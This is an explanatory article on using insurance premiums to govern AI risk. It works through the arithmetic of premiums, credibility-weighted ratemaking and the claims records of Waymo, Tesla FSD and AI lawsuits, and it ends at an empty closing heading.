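# Insurance premiums as a governance signal for AI risk

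## What is an insurance premium, and how could it steer the makers and users of AI?

An insurance premium is the price a customer pays for an insurer's promise to cover certain losses over a stated period, usually a year. The insurer has to set the price before anyone knows whether a loss will occur, so a premium is also an estimate of risk, made by a company that loses money if the estimate is too low.

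Some legal scholars and insurance start-ups want to use that estimate to govern artificial intelligence, an idea usually called "regulation by insurance". If insurers charge less for safer AI systems, the firms that build AI models (developers) and the firms that use them (deployers) have a financial reason to make their systems safer, without a regulator having to write a rule saying how. Whether this works depends a good deal on how insurers set their prices.

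### The parts of a premium

The core of a premium is the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, compiled by staff of the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, calls the part of the price that covers this the "pure premium". The insurer then adds a loading for its expenses, the capital it must hold against a bad year, its uncertainty about its own estimate, and profit.

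An insurer rarely covers a loss in full. The limit is the most it will pay under a policy. The retention is the part of a loss that the insured bears before the insurer pays anything; a deductible is one form. A lower limit or a higher retention lowers the premium but leaves the insured to bear more of the potential loss.

Underwriting is the work of deciding whether to insure someone, on what conditions and at what price. Much of the difficulty is that the applicant knows more about its own risk than the insurer does. This produces adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest buyers to seek cover most when the insurer cannot tell them apart. Once the policy is in force there is also moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, builds his account of the subject on moral hazard: insurance reduces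 harm only when the insurer's efforts to hold losses down more than make up for the carelessness that the cover encourages. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, a start-up that develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance. AIUC did not finance the article, but it would gain if regulation by insurance caught on.)

### A worked example

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to answer customers' questions, and each year there is a 2% chance that the system misleads enough of them to cost the lender $5 million in damages. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. If 35% of the premium goes to loading, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected loss makes up the remaining 65%, and the premium is $100,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $153,800.

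The lender could add a safeguard, such as a human check on the riskiest answers, for $30,000 a year. This halves the chance of the loss to 1%, so the expected loss drops to $50,000. If the insurer can see the safeguard and believes that it works, the premium drops to about $76,900. Spending $30,000 saves the lender $76,900, so it buys the safeguard. Any discount above $30,000, about a fifth of the original premium, would be enough to persuade it.

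Now suppose the insurer bases the premium only on the lender's revenue. The premium stays at $153,800 whether or not the lender adds the safeguard, so the lender has no insurance reason to pay for it, though it may still want it to protect its reputation. An uninsured lender would have a stronger reason, because spending $30,000 would avoid $50,000 of expected loss. Insurance at a flat price therefore weakens the lender's incentive to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard.

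When one lender's safeguard cuts losses, the rate for the whole class of lenders eventually falls, but the lender that paid for the safeguard saves little. Among 100 identical lenders, one lender's safeguard lowers each lender's premium by about $770.

Flat pricing also drives careful firms away. If half of the lenders have the safeguard, the average expected loss is $75,000 and the flat premium is about $115,400. A careful lender pays that much to cover an expected loss of $50,000. If enough careful lenders leave because they think this is a bad deal, the premium rises back towards $153,800 for those who stay. This is called adverse selection, and it gives insurers a commercial motive to find out which firms are careful.

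However, checking that the safeguard exists and works costs money. The safeguard averts $50,000 of expected loss a year and costs $30,000, which leaves $20,000 to pay for the check. If the check costs more than that, insurer and lender together are better off without the check. The insurer can instead use a retention, the first part of a loss that the lender bears itself, which gives the lender a reason to take care without anyone having to verify the safeguard. But a retention would have to be large to be enough on its own. Under flat pricing, the lender must bear the first $3 million of the $5 million loss before the safeguard pays for itself.

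### Why the premium depends on liability

The $5 million in the example is what the lender would owe to other people. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and liability insurance covers the payments. Liability insurance matters here because much of the harm that worries AI policymakers would fall on people outside the firm. An insurer that covers a firm's liability estimates what the firm will have to pay rather than the harm itself.

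Suppose the lender's AI system does as much damage as before, but customers can prove their case only one time in five. The expected payment falls from $100,000 to $20,000, and the premium falls to about $30,800. The safeguard now cuts the premium by $15,400, which is less than its cost, so the lender does without it, even though the customers' expected harm has not changed.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, argue that insurance could not discipline AI companies by itself. A company that does not expect to be liable has no reason to buy liability cover. Requiring it to buy cover would not help, they say, because premiums would stop tracking risk wherever gaps in the law, legal immunities or weak enforcement let the company avoid paying. Both work on liability as a tool of AI policy and favour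 it, but this argument depends little on that preference.

A firm can also escape some of its liability if it is too poor to pay the damages a court might award. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If the lender owned only $1 million, its own expected loss would be 2% of that, or $20,000, and the safeguard would be worth $10,000 to it. Such a firm has little reason to insure the full $5 million voluntarily, which is the main argument for compulsory cover.

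| Situation | Lender's yearly cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard, before paying for it | Saving | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance; lender can pay in full | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Insured; insurer gives credit for the safeguard | $153,800 | $76,900 | $76,900 | Yes |
| Insured; insurer prices by revenue alone | $153,800 | $153,800 | $0 | No |
| Insured with credit for the safeguard; lender has to pay for one loss in five | $30,800 | $15,400 | $15,400 | No |
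| No insurance; lender owns only $1 million | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | No |

Because premiums are based on payouts, an insurer can also protect itself by fighting claims. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) concedes that spending on lawyers is sometimes a safer investment for liability insurers than spending on safety. Trout therefore wants clearer assignment of liability and more disclosure.

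### The ways an insurer can influence conduct

The discount in the example puts a price on care. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, call insurance prices "highly credible loss prevention signals", because an insurer has money at stake in setting them correctly and learns from claims when it has set them wrong. They make a similar point about safety advice, since an insurer pays for a covered loss whether its advice was good or bad, while a consultant pays for bad advice only if somebody proves negligence.

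A premium can also put a price on how much of an activity a firm does. Economists distinguish how carefully people drive from how many miles they drive, and both affect the number of accidents. A premium based on revenue ignores care, but it charges more to a lender that uses its AI system with more customers. In a 2026 article, Trout argues, partly on this basis, that even crude premiums would turn future damages into present costs and so slow a reckless race between AI companies. The argument holds, but such premiums would slow careful and careless firms alike, and only to the extent that the insurer's measure of activity tracks the danger. For example, a developer that gives a model away may earn no revenue from it and still cause harm.

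Insurers can also influence behaviour without finely graded prices. They can make safeguards a condition of cover and refuse to pay a claim if the insured broke the terms. Conditions are useful where the insurer believes a precaution helps but cannot say by how much. Baker and Swedloff note that insurers often recommend precautions without offering a discount, because checking compliance would cost too much or they lack the data to put a value on the precaution.

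Insurers use inspections to set both prices and conditions. For AI, an inspection could be an audit or "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to see how it fails. An insurer can also refuse cover altogether. Refusal hurts a firm only if it needs the policy, and some AI firms apparently do. Trout, Dattani and Kvist report in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller AI vendors buy insurance to win contracts with large companies, and have to install the safeguards that insurers require. Dattani and Kvist are co-founders of AIUC and Trout was then a consultant to it, so they were describing their own market.

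### Fire insurers and electricity

Advocates of AI insurance often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation whose "UL" mark appears on electrical goods. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, a young electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, then set up a small laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment. His first test, on 24 March 1894, was on an asbestos insulation paper that its manufacturer claimed would not burn. Two associations of fire insurers, which *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* names as the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association, gave financial support.

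The insurers paid for inspections because they had to cover the damage when buildings burned, and electricity was so new that they needed someone to tell them which equipment was dangerous. The story illustrates insurers paying for safety knowledge, but it is not evidence that premiums made anyone's wiring safer.

Manufacturers, not insurers, now pay for UL's tests. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) thinks this still works for household goods because a bad product would mostly hurt its buyers, who therefore want it tested honestly. He does not expect it to work for the most capable AI systems, because so much of the risk falls on people who did not buy them. He would rather have an insurer with its own capital at risk check those systems.

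### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the case for AI insurance is that premiums can steer AI faster than law can, since a legislature can take years to pass one statute. Trout and colleagues argue that government rules will either be too broad or go out of date, while markets adapt more quickly. In Weil's account, insurers write commercial liability cover one year at a time and adjust the premium as the insured's operations change, and a major step such as training a new frontier model would prompt a fresh assessment.

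For premiums to steer AI companies toward safer systems, the companies must face liability that they can and will have to pay, and they must buy insurance against it. Insurers must be able to tell a safer system from a more dangerous one early enough for the difference to matter, and must offer a discount larger than the cost of the safeguard. The need for liability is in tension with the promise that insurance can move faster than the law, because courts and legislatures decide who is liable. Existing tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, already creates liability for some harms, but premiums won't reflect the harms it leaves out.

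It is even harder to tell how risky one system is compared with another. Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk because, they argue, nobody can feasibly measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, which applies only after harm has happened. But setting a premium also requires estimating risk in advance. An insurer can use a rougher estimate than a tax authority could defend, and can charge extra to cover its uncertainty, but a rough price for a whole industry does not reward one developer's precautions. Trout and colleagues themselves say that sophisticated risk models for frontier AI are missing, and AIUC's business is to supply them.

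The sharpest critics are Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*. They expect insurers to price AI cover by company size and industry, as they say most do for cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. That would keep insurers solvent, but AI companies could not lower their premiums by spending on safety, as in the revenue row of the table. They add that officials and businesses once hoped insurers would bring the same speed to cybersecurity, since they revise policies yearly, but in the critics' view this never happened.

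Even some supporters of insurance expect the government to do a good deal first. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, praises insurance as one of America's most effective safety regulators. It also asks the government to license independent verifiers, speed up work on standards that auditors can check against, and prepare a federal backstop, which is a promise to pay for losses too large for private insurers.

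The weak claim is that premiums help where losses are frequent and measurable. It requires only enough similar losses to estimate a rate, systems that stay similar long enough for that rate to still apply, and precautions that an insurer can inspect or detect from insurance claims. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that AI risks may be predictable in narrow uses where firms have deployed AI for some time, and they cite the AI performance guarantees that a few insurers have sold for years. But they deny that this predictability extends to the dangers people usually mean by AI safety. Weil is more hopeful because tighter security and closer monitoring, which reduce ordinary insurable losses, may also make a catastrophe less likely.

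Trout (2025) raises a different difficulty for the weak claim. He argues that insurance adds least for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because customers leave and sue, so the seller already has reason to be careful. He finds the most room for improvement in catastrophic harm to outsiders, where firms' incentives are worst. If he is right, premiums are least needed for the risks where insurers can calculate them most easily.

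## How do past losses become a rate?

Insurers turn past losses into prices through a process called ratemaking. An insurer groups similar customers into a class and works out what an average member costs to cover. It then adjusts this average for each customer, partly based on the customer's own losses. The rate is the price for one unit of activity, such as a mile driven, and the premium is the rate multiplied by the number of units.

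### From claims to a class rate

An insurer that covers taxi fleets for the harm their cars do to other people needs a unit of exposure, a measure of the activity that can produce losses. For vehicles, the natural unit is the mile. Insurers that cover injuries to employees use payroll, and an insurer covering the lender's AI system from the earlier example could count the transactions the system handles. A good measure rises with the danger and is hard for the customer to misreport.

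Suppose the fleets in the class drove 500 million miles last year and the insurer has received 1,800 claims so far. More will come, because some injured people take months to make a claim. The insurer checks how claim counts grew in earlier years. If 90% of the eventual claims had usually arrived by this point, it divides 1,800 by 0.9 and predicts 2,000 in total. The claim frequency is then 2,000 ÷ 500, or 4 claims per million miles.

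The insurer also needs the severity, the average payment per claim. The average of the claims it has already paid is usually too low, since serious injuries take the longest to settle. So it estimates what the open claims will cost and raises old payments to next year's prices. If that gives $15,000 a claim, the expected loss is 4 × $15,000, or $60,000 per million miles, which is 6 cents a mile. With a loading of 35% of the premium, as in the lender example, the rate is 6 ÷ 0.65, or about 9.2 cents a mile. A fleet that drives 12.5 million miles a year pays about $1.15 million.

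The correction for late claims works only if this year's claims arrive in the same pattern as earlier ones, and a new technology has no earlier pattern. In the preprint *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) expects claims from self-driving cars, which are full of sensors, to emerge faster, but leaves a suitable correction to future work.

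### How much an insured's own record counts

At the class average of 4 claims per million miles, the fleet that drives 12.5 million miles a year would be expected to have 50 claims a year. Suppose it had only 11. That is 78% fewer than expected, and its owner would like a correspondingly lower premium. The insurer has to decide how much of the difference comes from safer driving and how much from luck.

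Adjusting a premium by the insured's own losses is called experience rating. The usual formula is a weighted average:

new rate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average

Z is the credibility of the record, a number from 0 to 1. The insurer relies only on the fleet's record when Z is 1 and ignores it when Z is 0. Venter's *Credibility* (1987) contrasts this weighting with classical statistics, which had estimated a quantity only from directly relevant observations. By 1987, actuaries, who calculate rates, had been mixing in related information for most of a century.

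One way to choose Z is to decide how precise a record must be before the insurer relies on it alone. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* calls this limited fluctuation credibility, since it aims to keep rates from fluctuating by chance. A common standard requires a 90% probability that the observed number of claims falls within 5% of the true average.

If claims occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. When the average is n claims, the standard deviation is √n, or 1/√n as a share of the average. About 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. For that range to extend 5% either side of the average, 1.645/√n must equal 0.05. The insurer therefore needs n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims, according to BattleActs, a study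 site for actuarial exams.

A fleet with fewer than 1,082 claims gets partial credibility. The insurer reduces Z, the weight on the fleet's own record, until chance would move the rate by no more than 5%, with 90% probability. For a fleet with n claims, that means setting Z × 1.645/√n equal to 0.05, which simplifies to Z = √(n/1082).

For 11 claims, Z is √(11/1082), or about 0.10. The new rate corresponds to 0.10 × 11 + 0.90 × 50, or about 46 claims instead of 50. The premium falls by about 8%, which saves the fleet roughly $91,000. If the insurer had based the premium only on the fleet's own record, the fleet would have saved about $900,000.

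The lender in the earlier example needed a discount of about a fifth for its safeguard to pay for itself, so an 8% discount would not have been enough. It would also have little claims record, because with a 2% chance of a loss each year it can expect one claim in 50 years. Together, 100 identical lenders would need 541 years to produce 1,082 claims.

### Why strong evidence barely moves the rate

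A statistician would have no doubt that the taxi fleet is safer than average. If its true average were 50 claims a year, the chance of seeing 11 or fewer would be about 1 in 33 billion. That is overwhelming evidence by the standards of a significance test, and an 8% discount looks far too small beside it.

The significance test shows only that the fleet differs from the average. The 1,082-claim standard concerns how precisely the record measures the fleet's own rate, and 11 claims are too few to measure it well. A 90% confidence interval runs from about 6 claims to about 18, so the fleet could be anywhere from 64% to 88% better than average. The insurer therefore should not treat 11 as exact, but even 18 is far below 46, so the imprecision does not justify charging for 46 claims.

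The square-root rule produces this result because it does not depend on how much the fleets in a class differ. It keeps rates stable, which customers and regulators may value, but it can predict a fleet's claims poorly. Oddly, if the insurer calculates Z from actual claims, a fleet with no claims has a Z of 0 and gets no discount. The insurer can avoid this by using the number of claims that the class average predicts. With 50 predicted claims, the fleet's Z rises to about 0.21 and its discount to 17%.

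A Bayesian insurer starts instead from a prior, which here is its belief about how widely fleets differ, formed before it sees this fleet's record. The credibility formula becomes Z = n/(n + k), where n is the number of claims that the class average predicts and k is the variation due to chance divided by the variation between fleets. The more fleets differ, the smaller k is and the more weight the insurer gives the record, because an unusual record is less likely to be luck. For Poisson claims, k equals 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of the fleets' true rates as a share of the class average.

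Mahler (1986), in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two methods: the number of claims needed for full credibility is about eight times k. A standard of 1,082 claims therefore corresponds to a k of about 135. Using that k means assuming that most fleets' true rates lie within about 9% of the average, in which case a record 78% better than average is mostly luck.

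| How the insurer sets Z | Z | Claims it charges for | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule, counting 11 actual claims | 0.10 | 46.1 | 8% |
| Square-root rule, counting 50 predicted claims | 0.21 | 41.6 | 17% |
| Bayesian, fleets differ by about 9% (k = 135) | 0.27 | 39.5 | 21% |
| Bayesian, fleets differ by about 25% (k = 16) | 0.76 | 20.5 | 59% |
| Bayesian, fleets differ by about 50% (k = 4) | 0.93 | 13.9 | 72% |

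The record is the same in every row, so whether the fleet saves 8% or 72% depends on the insurer's beliefs about the class. A narrow prior may suit human taxi fleets, which hire from much the same pool of drivers. It suits automated driving less well, because a new system could be far better or far worse than any human fleet. But a prior can also be too wide. When Jang tried a standard wide prior for self-driving cars, his forecasts for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude, so he narrowed the prior.

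Claims vary in severity, so estimating total losses takes more claims than estimating frequency. *A Note on Full Credibility for Estimating Claim Frequency* accepts the figure of 1,082 claims for frequency alone, and only when the insureds are alike and their claims independent. To estimate total losses to the same precision, the insurer divides the payments' standard deviation by their average, squares the result, adds one, and multiplies the sum by 1,082. If the standard deviation is three times the average, the requirement rises tenfold, to 10,820 claims.

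### The loss record of self-driving cars

No other automated system has a loss record as full as that of self-driving cars. Their activity is easy to measure in miles, and crashes usually leave damage that somebody can claim for. It is also becoming clearer who pays. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, expect liability to move from drivers to the companies that make the vehicles and their software. They add that manufacturers can bear their own losses more easily than individual drivers can, which may reduce the demand for motor insurance. (Three of the seven authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research arm.)

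Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2023, Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), compared Waymo's liability claims with those of privately owned cars. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the human baseline came from more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles between 2016 and 2021, adjusted to the ZIP codes where Waymo drove. According to the article, claims are preferable to police records because people report them more often and under more consistent standards.

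Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had no bodily injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. That is a 76% reduction, but it is based on about three claims. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, also point out that the human baseline used estimates of how far insured people drive each year, and these may be wrong. If people drove more than estimated, their true claim rate per mile was lower and Waymo's advantage smaller, and the reverse if they drove less.

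A larger study followed in December 2024, covering 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Over those miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. Waymo (2024) reported that this was 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The human baseline came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent human-driven cars with driver-assistance features.

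Waymo has an obvious interest in such results, and Tilia Gode, who runs risk and insurance at the company, co-wrote the study, though Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the partnership with Swiss Re as unpaid. The main safeguard against counting losses too favorably is that claims come from outsiders who want money. A company can influence how many claims it settles or fights, but it cannot easily erase them.

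By these percentages, human drivers would have produced about 100 claims over the same distance. Waymo's 11 claims are even further below the average than the taxi fleet's, but because the square-root rule counts actual claims, it would give Waymo a discount of only about 9%. The rule also means that a safer fleet has to drive further to earn full credit for its safety. At Waymo's claim rate, a fleet would have to drive about 2.5 billion miles to reach 1,082 claims, compared with about 270 million for human drivers.

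Waymo has now driven a total of 220.6 million miles without a human driver, according to *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human* by NetChoice, a trade association that promotes the technology. The 2024 claims study covers about a ninth of that distance. Newer studies mostly use crash reports instead of claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

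In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by car insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Its researchers started with reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety agency, covering 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. About 22% qualified, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

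Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for people. IIHS found that Waymo crashed 76% less often than people in Phoenix and 71% less often in Los Angeles, but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, too few for a meaningful comparison.

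The comparison has other limits. Waymo did not carry passengers on freeways during the study period, and half of its crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis also often travel empty, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes can lower the injury rate because fewer people are in the car to be hurt. The human average, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers, is a fair benchmark for the effect on public safety, but an insurer choosing between a robotaxi fleet and a well-run human fleet would want to compare those two fleets directly.

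Claims and crash studies provide more evidence about frequency than severity. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts. "Nuclear verdicts" are exceptionally large jury awards. If injury claims became 90% rarer but the average payment rose tenfold, the expected loss would not change, and two bodily injury claims are too few to rule that out.

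Insurers have even less data on other robotaxi companies than on Waymo. Robotaxi companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS wants a national system that collects both. NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, similarly argues that insurers need credible data on claim frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before they can rate automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). NAMIC's members would benefit from this data, but the ratemaking steps do require it.

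### Policies that charge less for automated miles

In 2017, the Ohio start-up Root began offering a discount to owners of Teslas with Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Fortune (2017) reports that Root relied on a federal finding that Tesla crash rates fell by almost 40% after the steering feature became available. Owners got the discount for having the software, regardless of how much they used it.

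In January 2026, Lemonade, another American insurer, launched a policy that cuts the per-mile rate by roughly 50% while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is on, according to Claims Journal (2026). FSD can drive most routes, but the owner still has to supervise it. InsideEVs reports that Tesla sends Lemonade data from the car showing when FSD is on and which version is installed.

The saving on the whole premium is smaller than 50%, because Lemonade also charges a base rate. Suppose a driver pays $60 a month plus 6 cents a mile and drives 1,000 miles, half of them with FSD. The bill falls from $120 to $105, a 12.5% discount. Electrek reports that Tesla's own insurance business takes at most 10% off certain parts of the premium for customers who use FSD for at least half their driving. For this driver the two discounts are fairly close, although Electrek calls Lemonade's five times bigger.

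Lemonade justifies its 50% discount by saying on its sales page that FSD is "twice as safe". An insurer may set a price lower than its loss data would support to win new customers, so the discount is weak evidence of the software's safety. Also, if drivers use FSD on easy roads and take over on difficult ones, the software will look safer than it is. The car's data could help Lemonade correct for this, provided it compares similar roads and decides how to attribute crashes that occur just after a driver takes over.

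Fleet policies avoid that difficulty because no human driver shares the driving. In September 2026 Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, for its planned European service. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that the partnership covers fleet insurance, general and product liability, and claims handling, starting in Germany. Cash.Online's *Autonome Robotaxis* adds that the companies will study loss trends together and plan to publish jointly once they have enough operating data. Such publications could fill gaps in the record, though both companies would have a commercial interest in what they reported.

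### Whether a record survives a software update

Lemonade tells customers that prices will go down as FSD improves. An insurer that makes this promise has to decide how well losses under an old version predict losses under a new one. Experience rating assumes that the insured will behave next year much as it did last year. Jang argues that this is roughly true of human drivers, who change gradually as a population, but that each software release changes the risk abruptly. A release can also change every car in a fleet at once.

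If the insurer starts a new record with every release, a fleet that updates often will never earn much of a discount. But if it carries the whole record forward, a fleet whose update makes the cars more dangerous will keep its discount until the claims arrive. As a compromise, the insurer can give old miles less weight. If it halves the weight of the taxi fleet's earlier miles after an update, the 50 predicted claims count as 25. The discount then falls from 72% to 67% with k = 4, and from 21% to 12% with k = 135. The right weight depends on how much updates usually change the claim rate, which the insurer can learn only by watching several updates.

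Jang tries to estimate this from public data. He uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles, and begins with the Bühlmann–Straub formula, which is the Bayesian formula above with miles in place of predicted claims. His results show how credibility works in a real portfolio:

| City | Miles (millions) | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles | Z | Rate after blending |
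|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.29 | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's crash rate is more than three times that of Phoenix, but its record is so short that the formula moves its estimated rate almost all the way to the average of 5.59. With these weights, a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of its estimate. The table also uses crash reports, which companies file regardless of fault and which are more than ten times as frequent as liability claims, so an insurer that used it unadjusted would badly overstate what it will have to pay.

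The data are much less informative about software. Jang can distinguish only three versions, and one of them accounts for about 99% of the crash records. His model estimates a far higher crash rate for that version than for the other two. But the public record contains no mileage by version, and a version that did nearly all the driving would have nearly all the crashes even if it were as safe as the others. The difference in estimated rates may therefore only reflect how the model divides the miles among versions.

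This uncertainty carries over to his forecasts for cities where he assumes Waymo has no record. For Boston, the central forecast is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.28. For Miami, the interval runs from 0.05 to 11.3. The central forecasts for Boston, Miami and Denver are well below the lowest rate in the table, apparently because they leave out the large effect the model attributes to the main software version. An insurer that expected the same software to drive in Boston would have reason to base its premium on several times as many crashes.

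Mileage and claims for each software release would allow a much better estimate. Lemonade already receives the software version from Tesla, and an insurer could require the same data as a condition of covering a robotaxi fleet.

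## What records of AI losses exist, and how have insurers responded to the gaps?

The available records of AI losses are lawsuit counts, some incident counts, and whatever insurers have in their own claims files. None of these yet lets an insurer calculate a loss rate like the losses per mile of a robotaxi fleet, because chatbots and AI agents have no equivalent of mileage. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks such as moving money or changing software with little human supervision, and people may not notice their mistakes for months. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, but since January 2026 a growing number of insurers have been preparing to exclude it.

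### Counts of lawsuits and incidents

The best-known lawsuit figures come from Testudo, a start-up that sells insurance against lawsuits over generative AI, which produces text, images or code. CSIS reports Testudo's finding that the cumulative number of these lawsuits in the United States rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, and 137% in the last year. A cumulative total can never fall, and the 978% rise is hard to interpret without the starting number. If the 137% also refers to the cumulative total, plaintiffs filed 58% of the lawsuits in 2025. Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, separately estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against US businesses in 2025, up 140% on the year before.

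A count of lawsuits is a count of accusations, so it includes suits that will fail. It also leaves out complaints that firms settle before anyone sues, and it doesn't show the amounts involved. It is still of some use to liability insurers, which often have to pay for the defence even when the plaintiff loses.

Incident counts cover more ground. The Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about AI, lists 362 incidents in 2025, up 55%, which implies about 234 in 2024. The people who compile such counts work from news stories and other public reports. As Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out, public databases therefore inherit the biases of what gets published, lack the detail that pricing requires, and include diffuse social harms that nobody could sue over. (AIUC led this study, with co-authors from insurers, brokers, universities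 and AI developers.)

The totals also depend heavily on what counts as an incident. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a companion paper that draws on 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. That is at least a thousand a year, roughly three times the Stanford figure.

Even with a complete count of incidents, an insurer could not calculate a rate without a unit of exposure, such as the miles driven by the taxi fleets, and there is no agreed measure of how much AI people use. AIUC has tried to build one. It combined data on messages, business spending and tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) into a usage index, and public data on incidents and lawsuits into an incident index. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents rose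 about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

AIUC warns that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions, and that each index combines very different things. Measuring usage in tokens can also mislead insurers. If a new model uses ten times as many tokens to answer the same question, measured usage rises tenfold even though nobody is relying on the model more often, and the model appears safer only because its answers are longer.

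### Insurers' own claims

Insurance claims ought to be the best record of AI losses, because each one comes with a payment and a policy showing what the insurer covered. But Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the AI policies they studied. Two of the specialist sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been selling this cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has backed guarantees of AI performance since 2018 but does not publish the losses.

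Ordinary business policies have also paid for some AI losses. CSIS cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who use this point to argue that fears about AI's insurability are exaggerated. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI.

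Losses caused by AI are hard to find in insurers' claims records. When an AI system gives bad professional advice or rejects job applicants unfairly, the insurer records the claim as negligence or discrimination. The payment raises the average loss for everyone in the class, but the insurer does not learn that AI was the cause unless someone goes back and labels the claim. If the loss is smaller than the retention, the insurer may never hear of it.

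### Losses from $600 to $1.5 billion

Publicly known cases vary enormously in size. CSIS uses four of them to argue that AI losses have no stable average:

| Case | Amount | What the amount represents | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | CAD 812 (about US$600) | Tribunal award | False information about refunds |
| Arup, an engineering firm | $25 million | Money stolen | Fraud using deepfake video of executives |
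| Wolf River Electric v. Google | $110 million | Demand in a lawsuit | Allegedly false statements about a business |
| Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Settlement | Copyright infringement |

The four cases involve different kinds of failure, but CSIS describes them all as a system confidently generating false content, which makes the differences in the amounts seem more puzzling than they are. In the Arup theft, the AI did what the criminals wanted, and Anthropic's settlement was over copyright. An insurer would put these two cases in separate classes from each other and from the other two. Air Canada and Wolf River belong together because both involve an AI system that allegedly made something up. Their amounts still differ by a factor of about 180,000, although the $110 million in Wolf River is only what the company is asking for.

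When losses vary this much, the largest one can dominate the average. The four amounts average $409 million, but only $45 million without Anthropic's. Suppose an insurer had 1,000 chatbot claims, 999 for $1,000 each and one for $100 million. By the formula in the previous section, it would need about 1.06 million claims to estimate total losses to the usual standard, compared with 1,082 if all claims were the same size. Limits make a poorly understood risk like this easier to price. A limit of $1 million per claim would cut the number of claims needed to about 271,000.

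### Why the records stay thin

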